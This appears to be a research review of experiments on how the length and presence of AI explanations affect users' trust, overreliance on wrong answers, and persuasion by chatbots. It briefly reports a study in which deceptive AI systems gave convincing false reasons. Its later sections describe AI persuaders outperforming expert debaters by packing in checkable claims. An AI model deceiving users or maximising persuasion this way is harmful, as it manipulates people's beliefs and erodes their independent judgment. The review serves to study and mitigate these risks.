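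Participants also had no way to check the answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people could follow links and search for information, and they were more confident in the LLM's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, whether or not the interface displayed the model's uncertainty. A long explanation may have less influence on someone who has just opened a reliable source, or it may give that person more claims to look up.

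### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-length experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Two studies are fairly similar, but neither varied length alone.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions. One group saw only GPT-5's answer, and a second also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third group saw the full reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, before they could reveal its answer. The researchers chose the problems so that each model got five of the ten right.

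| | Answer only | With summary | With full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answer (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| AUC of that confidence | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |

The summary raised trust without helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, much as the longer explanations had raised confidence in the earlier study. But people's confidence in their own answers did not differ reliably between the groups, and trust was no higher with full reasoning than with a summary. People who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems. Length may not be the cause, since the text they saw came from a different model and the answer was behind a button. About a tenth of that group described the reasoning as a burden.

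The other study used a more similar task. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked high school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures for precision (the share of answers judged right that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people judged right).

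| Shown with the answer | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 75% | 58% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and explanations persuade people without informing them. Their results are less discouraging than that, because most of the additional answers participants accepted were right. Participants judged 60.4% of the answers correctly with the full reasoning and 53.8% with no explanation. With 25 people assigned to each group, the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, reasoning that a model produces before it answers may give readers clues that GPT-3.5's after-the-fact explanations did not, and cutting it would remove those clues. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because people accepted about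 as many answers with raw reasoning as with explanations written afterwards, which are usually much shorter.

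## Smaller experiments: a threshold, a middle length, and length chosen by the user

A designer who wants to limit the length of a chatbot's answers has to decide how short to make them. Steyvers and colleagues compared only long explanations, short explanations and no explanation, which leaves most possible limits untested.

### A threshold in route recommendations

In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) had participants choose a route with the help of an AI's recommendation and varied the length of its Japanese explanation. In the first experiment, people trusted the AI more and accepted its recommendations more often when it gave an explanation than when it gave none, but explanations of 300 characters did no better than those of 100. The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations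 with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000. Trust ratings did not change with length.

Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that there is a threshold at about 100 characters, which they equate with 50 English words. At that rate, their explanations ranged from about 25 to 500 words. The threshold's position is uncertain, because they report no significant difference between 50 and 100 characters. Acceptance could stop rising anywhere between 50 and 300 characters.

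If acceptance stops rising once explanations reach a threshold length, most word caps will have no effect on it. Suppose users accept 60% of recommendations with a 25-word explanation and 70% with any explanation of 50 words or more. Cutting explanations from 400 words to 100 would save reading time but leave acceptance at 70%. Only a cap below 50 words would lower acceptance, and it would leave room for only two or three sentences, so users would also lose most of the reasons.

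The results from Steyvers and colleagues fit a threshold near 50 words, since the median short explanation was below it for all three models and the median long one was above it. The experiment by Wood and her colleagues fits less well, because their short messages had more than 200 words and the longer ones still had more effect on the students who knew least.

Maehigashi and Yamada published the study as a one-page abstract without sample sizes, so the flat part of the curve may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Choosing a route was also partly a matter of taste, so the results can't show whether the extra acceptances at 300 characters were mistakes.

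### Fewer words or less evidence

The content of an explanation may matter more than its word count. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested explanations short enough for a smartwatch. The 44 participants watched videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, imagined being the wearer, and accepted or dismissed an action that an AI recommended, such as opening a running playlist. Some explanations were short, ordinary sentences. Others listed only the wearer's apparent goal, activity, location and the object in use.

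People accepted about 7 percentage points more recommendations with the four items than with the sentences or with no explanation. The sentences did not increase acceptance. A simple threshold of 50 words would not predict that a few well-chosen words would raise acceptance. Both kinds of explanation raised trust by a little under half a point on a seven-point scale. Trust did not differ significantly between them even though acceptance differed, a pattern also seen in the route experiment. The system had low confidence in half of the recommendations, but Wang and colleagues report a single acceptance rate for all of them, so some of the extra acceptances may have been of poor recommendations.

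A larger experiment, reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), varied the amount of evidence in AI responses. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading a response. Low-detail responses contained one key fact and one source, while high-detail responses contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. The researchers estimated that, with more detail, the odds of a person switching sides were about 2.4 times as high and beliefs moved 3.7 points further toward the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Yet participants rated the AI's influence on them almost the same, at 62 out of 100 with high detail and 59 with low.

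If more evidence persuades people, extra length in the route explanations may have stopped raising acceptance because it added nothing useful. A cap that cut real evidence could then lower acceptance even if it were set well above 50 words. Lower acceptance might not help users, though. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the AI was right about every factual claim, and the share of those claims that people judged correctly rose from 63% to 80% after they read its responses. The experiment can't show how much the same detail would have made a wrong answer more persuasive.

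### Medium-length answers and planted errors

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, did test wrong answers. They asked 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser, a critical thinking test that many employers use in hiring. One question gives a statement about the importance of free speech in modern society and asks whether the statement assumes that free speech has not always been important in democracies. Each answer worked through the reasoning and ended with a yes or no. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers put an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged.

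The table gives the estimated rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Right answers accepted | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Overreliance was therefore 46% for medium answers, 69% for long ones and about 75% for short ones. People accepted at least as many correct answers at medium length as at the other lengths. If this result is reliable, a length limit could reduce overreliance by cutting long answers to medium length, but could increase it by making them too short.

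Counting only total acceptances would have hidden most of this. If half of the answers at each length had been wrong, people would have accepted about 74% of both the short and the long answers and 63% of the medium ones, so the medium answers would simply have looked less persuasive.

Friedman and colleagues predicted that medium answers would do best, partly because Chen and colleagues (2025) found that people who took notes with a moderate amount of AI help did better on a test than those who had more help. They used one answer per question, of between 42 and 150 words, and sorted the answers into thirds by length afterwards, rather than writing each answer at three lengths. "Medium" therefore means around the median of 70 words, which Steyvers and colleagues would have counted as long for one of their models.

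Each question had an answer of only one length, so the effect of length is mixed up with the difficulty of the question. The seven wrong answers were divided among three groups, so at least one group had no more than two. If the medium group had two, and 20 of the 24 participants caught the first error but only 6 caught the second, the total would be 26 catches out of 48, or 54%, with 20 of the 26 coming from one easy question.

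The statistical model gave each question its own baseline, to allow for some being harder than others. But nobody saw the same question with a longer or shorter answer, so the model can't show how people would have judged it. The model also had no baseline for each participant, although the same 24 people judged all 15 answers. If some of them were generally more suspicious than others, intervals that accounted for this would probably be wider than the published ones. Even with the published intervals, a rough calculation suggests that the difference between medium and short answers is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and that the difference between medium and long answers is just within the range of chance.

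The planted errors were also unusual because the reasoning contradicted the conclusion, whereas an LLM's reasoning normally supports its mistakes. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A careful reader could catch such an error without knowing the subject, provided the answer included its reasoning. Most people missed the errors in the short answers, even though these took well under a minute to read. This is evidence against the idea that brevity makes people more careful, but it is weak evidence about mistakes that come with a plausible argument.

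### Letting users choose the length

In the experiments described so far, the researchers or the model determined the length. Users can also ask for a shorter answer, and some chatbots have had a button for it. *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, by Lee, Hua and Alayoubi, reports an experiment in which 194 people asked Google's chatbot Gemini four controversial health questions. The researchers chose health controversies because participants might suspect misinformation in the answers. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One used Gemini as it was, one was invited to "feel free to explore customization options", and one was asked to customize the answers. The published version, *Shorter and Simpler* (2025), describes these options as ways to make responses shorter or longer.

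Lee and colleagues expected that customizing would make people feel more in control, that feeling in control would make Gemini seem more credible, and that this credibility would make them less inclined to check its answers. The first two predictions were correct. But people who saw Gemini as more credible were no less inclined to check, and those who felt more in control intended to check more.

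So one measure of Gemini's authority went up while another went down. Users who have just told a chatbot to rewrite its answer may think of the text as a draft, which would explain both their better opinion of the tool and their greater willingness to question it. Users who ask for a short answer also know that it is abridged, which they might not realise if a developer had made the chatbot brief by default.

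These results depend on a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. If customizing raises a person's sense of control by $a$ points, and each extra point of control goes with $b$ more points of intention to check, then the indirect effect is

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.25$, customizing would raise the intention to check by 0.2 points through the sense of control. Random assignment supports $a$, because the groups differed only in their instructions, but not $b$, because nobody assigned people to feel in control. Confident people may feel more in control of software and also be more willing to check facts, which would make $b$ positive even if a sense of control had no effect on checking.

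The experiment compared people who had the length options with people who didn't. It did not compare short answers with long ones, and some participants could have used the options to make the answers longer. The researchers also asked whether participants intended to check, and people often don't follow through on that intention.

### Twenty-one extra words

Length sometimes varies as a side effect of something else, and researchers then try to adjust for it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) studied tone and personalization. They told 407 people in the UK that a fictional city planned to build flood barriers and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants then questioned an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but its tone was either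 neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. For half of the participants, it also explained the arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies, which Yazan and colleagues call contextualization.

| Assistant | Words per answer | Fall in confidence in the experts (of 100) | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualized | 118.5 | 4.4 | 54% |
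| Warm | 97.6 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, contextualized | 118.8 | 8.2 | 56% |

Contextualization added 21 words to the average answer. It also made the assistant less persuasive when the tone was neutral. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this may be the dilution effect, since remarks about someone's hobby are irrelevant to a flood budget. But contextualization added just as many words to the warm answers without making them less persuasive, so length can't explain the whole pattern.

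To test length more directly, they added it to their statistical model as a covariate, a variable that the model tries to hold constant. Leaving out personality and the other controls, the model has this form:

$$\text{fall in confidence} = b_0 + b_1 W + b_2 C + b_3 WC + b_4 L$$

$W$ is 1 for a warm assistant and 0 for a neutral one, $C$ is 1 for a contextualized assistant and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the average length of the answers a person received. The estimate of $b_4$ was slightly negative but not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so length did not predict persuasion.

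This evidence is much weaker than it would be if the researchers had assigned length at random. About two thirds of the variation in length came from contextualization. The effect of length can be separated from the effect of contextualization only by comparing people who had the same version of the assistant, and within each version the standard deviation of length was only 5 to 9 words. Participants could also add questions of their own, so a person who received longer answers may have asked harder questions or had a job that took longer to turn into an analogy. Such a person might also be harder to persuade, and the estimated effect of length would then include that difference.

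The estimate is also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, 21 extra words could have made the assistant anywhere from 8 points less persuasive to 3 points more. Contextualization lowered the neutral assistant's persuasiveness by about 7.6 points, so the extra words could account for all of that drop or none of it. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the length of the answers from their style, and recommend matching the lengths in future. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same contextualized answer with or without 21 words of padding.

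Even a perfect comparison of 98-word and 119-word answers would tell us little about a strict length limit. Both lengths are above the threshold that Maehigashi and Yamada propose, so we would also expect no difference from their results.

Decisions varied less across the four versions than confidence ratings did. Of the people who first approved the experts' budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant, and this rate did not differ significantly among the versions. A designer who looked only at confidence would have concluded that tone and contextualization meaningfully changed the assistant's influence.

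### What the four designs leave open

None of the studies of route advice, planted errors, customization and contextualization both assigned length at random and scored right and wrong answers separately, so they can't show whether a length limit reduces overreliance. The route and flood-budget tasks had no correct answer, and the Gemini study did not record which claims people accepted. Friedman and colleagues used questions with correct answers but asked a different question at each length.

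The route and flood experiments do give two more examples of one measure of authority changing while another stayed about the same.

Friedman and colleagues propose a better test, with answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. If each question had an answer of every length, and participants were randomly shown one of them, differences in question difficulty would no longer favour one length. The test would need many more than 24 people. If each person judged one wrong answer, it would take nearly 400 people at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50%. Having each person judge many answers would reduce that number, but if those answers varied in length, participants could compare short ones with long ones, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

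## Answers with and without an explanation

Under the strictest length limit, an AI gives its answer without an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in such answers, but confidence ratings don't measure whether people follow fewer wrong answers.

### One sentence or a paragraph

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without an explanation in an experiment with 308 US adults. They registered the design and analysis plan in advance. Each person answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Four of Theta's answers were right and four were wrong. Half were a single sentence, and half added an explanation, for a paragraph of up to 180 words. Half also came with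 three links to outside sources. Each person saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once. People could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

ChatGPT wrote the explanations. For the wrong answers, the researchers gave it the answer and asked why that answer was correct. Participants never learned which answers were right.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Would ask a follow-up (right answers) | Would ask a follow-up (wrong answers) |
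|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

People who saw Theta's answer without an explanation accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed. Nobody answered before seeing Theta's answer, so the people counted as accepting a wrong answer include some who would have made the same mistake alone.

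When answers had no links, removing the explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers (overreliance) by about 5 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 11. When answers had links, the drops were about 9 and 6.5 points. The 5-point drop alone could be chance, but a rough calculation that combines answers with and without links gives a drop in overreliance of nearly 7 points, which is clearly more than chance.

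Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is right. If $a$ is the share of its answers that are right, $R$ the share of right answers that people accept and $W$ the share of wrong ones they accept, then on two-option questions

$$\text{share of questions the user gets right} = aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

Without links, removing the explanation raises users' accuracy by 4.6 points when the chatbot is wrong and lowers it by 11 points when the chatbot is right. If the chatbot is right a fraction $a$ of the time, removing the explanation helps users overall only if $4.6(1-a) > 11a$, or when $a$ is less than about 29%. With links, the break-even point is about 57%. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and gives no links, users would get 72% of questions right with explanations and 63% without them. This assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a better chatbot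 and on easier questions, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But the break-even points are low enough that removing explanations looks like a poor general policy for a chatbot that is usually right.

The balance would be better if explanations of wrong answers were more convincing than explanations of right ones. That can happen when the AI is deceptive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged news headlines or trivia statements after an AI system gave a verdict with or without a reason. Deceptive systems that gave reasons were more convincing than honest ones, perhaps because they could choose whichever reason sounded best, whether or not it was true.

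### The questions people would have asked

Participants could write a follow-up question for Theta but never saw a reply. They wanted to ask one after about 70% of the bare answers and 28% of the explained ones. In an ordinary chat, many would presumably have asked "why?" and got the explanation that the length limit had removed. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people can't get an explanation, which is a stricter limit than most chatbots could enforce.

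Follow-up prompts might also do little to correct mistakes. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then revisited them with follow-up prompts. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

People spent only about 2 seconds longer on a question when a right answer came with an explanation than when it came alone, and about 10 seconds longer when the answer was wrong. A 100-word paragraph takes most people at least 20 seconds to read, so they either skimmed the explanations or spent some of the time they saved on bare answers thinking.

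Links added text too, but they reduced overreliance from 78% to 68% when there was no explanation, and raised acceptance of right answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

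Some of these effects may come from the contrast between answers, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they went against Theta's advice when it gave no explanation, and 29 wrote that they did so when it gave no links. Users of a chatbot that never explained its answers might be less suspicious.

### Arguments on both sides

If explanations persuade people because they give reasons for the answer, a longer text that also gives reasons against it might not persuade them. Palod and colleagues tested this in their experiment on entrance-exam problems, where after-the-fact explanations of up to 250 words had made people accept more answers of both kinds. They gave another group up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 words on why it might be incorrect.

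| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Readers who found the text helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% | – |
| Reasons for | 75% | 58% | 44% | 83% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 72% |

The two-sided text could be twice as long as the one-sided text, yet people accepted fewer wrong answers after reading it. They also accepted more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, which was true of no other format. But each group had only 25 people, and each person saw only four wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference in overreliance between the two texts could be due to chance.

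The fourth column gives what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that were accepted, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose people see 100 right and 100 wrong answers. With the answer alone, they accept 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so 53 of 114 accepted answers are wrong, or 46%. With one-sided explanations, they accept 75 and 58, so 58 of 133 are wrong, or 44%. Overreliance rises by 5 points while false trust falls by about 3. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But by their own definition, the answer alone had the highest false trust of all five formats. False trust was 42% with full reasoning traces, although people accepted slightly more wrong answers with them than with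 the answer alone.

It is also unclear why the two-sided text worked, if it did. In the example Palod and colleagues publish, the AI has solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists mistakes someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, without identifying any in the solution. Readers may have taken this as a general warning that the answer could be wrong. If so, a single sentence might have the same effect as 250 words of counterarguments.

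The best format seemed to depend on what people knew. Those who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 62% with the two-sided text. Those who thought they might solve it given time were correct 47% of the time with the answer alone and 64% with the two-sided text. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a person who can work out the answer needs no explanation to check the chatbot's, while someone who has only partly worked it out may benefit from being told what to consider.

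### Reasons at once, later or on request

A designer could also keep the explanation but hide it until the user asks for it. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions and an LLM's answers. The group that saw the model's step-by-step rationale along with each answer accepted 89% of the answers, the group that saw it after a short delay accepted 95%, and the group that had to press a button to reveal it accepted 88%. The groups did not differ significantly in these rates or in their ratings of trust and confidence.

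With about 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of around 10 points between the first and third groups. The questions were also easy, which left little room for acceptance to rise. One asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer already mentioned that Miami is in Florida. So people who never pressed the button had still read a short explanation, and those who pressed it read the same rationale as everyone else.

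Sun and colleagues varied whether the rationale was correct but not whether the answer was, so their experiment could not measure overreliance. One flawed rationale placed Miami in California, though the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, was correct. Participants accepted 86% of answers with flawed rationales and 94% of those with sound ones. Noticing bad reasoning led some participants to reject correct answers.

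Participants asked for a summary first, with the full reasoning available on request, which is much the same design that a length limit would suggest. This would keep the reasoning available to people who want to check an answer. But the people who most need to check may not open it, since few people opened the links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

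The case for keeping explanations is that some of them make mistakes easier to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about effort. A user can accept the AI's answer, work out the answer alone, or use the explanation to check it. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

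$$p \times B > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that checking will reveal an error, $B$ is the benefit of getting the answer right instead of wrong, and $C$ is the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth 10 cents. If solving the problem alone feels like 30 cents of work and following the explanation feels like 25, it makes sense to accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that brings the effort down to 5 cents changes the decision.

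In one study, people had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route through the maze highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were hard to solve alone.

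Other people got the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace step by step. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people who got no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

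A chatbot's explanation looks more like the written directions than the highlighted route, because it takes effort to read and a reader often can't compare it with anything that would expose a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that for most tasks, no explanation makes this easy. So when a length limit shortens an answer, it matters whether readers can use the remaining text to check it.

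| Explanation | What a reader must do to check the answer | Easier than working it out alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route through a large maze | Look for a wall across the line | Yes |
| The same route in words | Trace every step | Barely |
| Two population figures | Divide one by the other | Yes, if the figures are right |
| Several facts without sources | Look each one up | Often not |
| The relevant passage from a source | Read it | Usually |
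| Technical argument | Know the subject | Not for a beginner |

Theta's explanation for the Brazil question stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, including this one, contradicted the answer they were meant to support. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with these explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, averaged over answers with and without links. So the contradictions roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation, but didn't clearly make people less likely to accept a wrong answer than if they had seen no explanation. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed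 in other ways, but it is still discouraging that most people accepted answers that the explanations contradicted.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' results as evidence for separating features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it seem more authoritative. An explanation can do both, which may be why the results differed between the mazes and the chatbot answers. Directions through a maze have no style that could impress a reader, whereas ChatGPT's paragraph about a wrong answer is fluent and sounds informed.

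In a later experiment, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026, *Show me the evidence*) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone could check the verdicts easily, because two documents that the AI had used were a click away on the same screen. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. People could use each verdict or say that it needed more research.

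| Shown with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly affect people's use of right or wrong verdicts, although the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found. All three groups were much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than Theta's users had been. This difference can't be attributed to the documents alone because the tasks were too different, and choosing "more research" is easier than contradicting the AI. But people who had no explanation were much more likely to read all the evidence, and people who had one seem to have used it partly as a substitute for that reading.

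This suggests a better version of the strict length limit, in which the chatbot gives its answer and the supporting passage but doesn't explain why the passage matters. Some readers would lose out, though, because explanations can help them. One participant reported using them to spot errors in the AI's logic, and a passage is little use to someone who can't understand it.

A response can also be shortened by removing the answer and keeping the supporting material. *PaperTrail* cites research in which this reduced overreliance, but users often took longer and their reliance did not consistently become more appropriate.

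## An AI persuader held to human message length and speed

In the experiments on explanations, people mostly read one answer and then decided. But people also take advice from chatbots in conversation, where they can object and get a reply. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) both shortened and slowed an AI's messages throughout a conversation, and the AI changed people's opinions about 30% less.

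### Measuring a change of opinion

Participants rated a UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on three scales from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or a recent model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

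A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic, to measure how much ratings change when nobody argues for the policy. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between people who talked to a persuader and the control group, adjusted for what people thought beforehand. If the first group ends up at 62 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 12 percentage points, which means 12 points on the agreement scale rather than 12% of people changing sides.

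The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. They researched the policies in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI was still more persuasive. Then 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their old conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

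### Fifty-five words and a 92-second wait

The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. In the constrained version, the AI averaged about 55 words and replied after a delay of about 92 seconds.

Telling the models to write about 51 words did not work well, because some kept writing more and others less. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average, $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of the conversations already collected, the next request was

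$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Suppose the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The next request is for 45 words, because (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45. The lengths therefore matched on average, but individual messages could be much longer or shorter.

The table compares the constrained AI with the ordinary AI and the coached debaters. Several of its figures are calculated from published differences and percentages.

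| Persuader | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 294 | about 37 | about 14 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | about 12 | about 10 |
| Coached debaters | about 61 | about 5 | 9.7 |

The constraint lowered the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. In *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an interview for the science foundation Falling Walls, lead author Kobi Hackenburg calls this "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on".

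The AI lost its lead over the human debaters, but that lead is the wrong measure of a length limit. Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the researchers had to help the humans and handicap the AI to get a tie. The constrained AI still moved opinions about as much as some of the best debaters in the world. It kept about 70% of its effect with messages less than a fifth as long.

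The drop is still larger than expected from the route experiment by Maehigashi and Yamada. If their threshold of about 50 English words applied here, messages of 55 and 294 words should have worked about equally well. Either the threshold doesn't hold for political arguments, or the delay caused some of the difference.

### Weaker arguments, less learned

After the conversation, participants rated their partner on seven items. The constraint lowered ratings by about 12 points each for how strong the partner's arguments were and how much the participant had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell about half as much, by 6.8 and 6.4 points. The constrained AI also seemed more human, by 7.5 points.

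The ratings of argument strength and learning come closest to measuring perceived expertise in this experiment, but neither directly measures how much the partner seems to know. A barrister can argue a case well without being an expert on its subject, and a specialist may learn little from another specialist. The learning rating may also accurately reflect how much people learned, since a conversation with a third as many facts teaches less. Someone could therefore give a low learning rating and still think the partner was an authority who was short of time.

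The direction of cause is also uncertain. Participants gave these ratings after reconsidering the policy, and people who have just changed their minds may decide that the arguments were good. The constraint might therefore have lowered the ratings by making the AI less persuasive, rather than made the AI less persuasive by lowering the ratings. In the experiment by Wood and her colleagues, the students who thought a long-winded speaker more expert were not the ones he persuaded, which is a reason not to assume that higher ratings lead to persuasion.

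These results are also limited as evidence about the authority of AI because participants didn't know they were talking to an AI. The short, slow messages made it seem more like a person. A chatbot user knows they are talking to software, and might take a two-sentence reply from it differently from the same reply from a stranger.

### The number of checkable claims

Hackenburg and his co-authors think the AI persuades people by giving them more facts than a human can type. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a figure for what the monarchy costs taxpayers. The system did not count opinions, such as the view that a head of state should be elected.

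The idea comes from a much larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political positions. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions of the AI tested.

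They call this number "information density", and the debater experiment uses "fact density" in the same way. Both terms mean the number of claims in the whole conversation, not per 100 words. The constraint made the AI less persuasive and reduced the number of claims, but it seems to have packed them more tightly. It cut the words in each message by 81% but the claims in each conversation by only 68%. If the conversations had about the same number of messages, each 100 words contained about 70% more claims than without the constraint.

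If an AI's influence depends on how many claims it makes, a length limit that only removes padding will hardly reduce that influence. A chatbot could fit most of its facts into half the words and persuade people nearly as much. To reduce its influence, a limit would have to remove facts, which users also need to judge the advice.

Several results support the explanation. In the debater experiment, the average number of claims made by each type of persuader predicted its persuasive effect very closely ($R^2$ = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and better than word count did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. The ratings are also consistent with the explanation, since the constraint mostly affected the two items about information.

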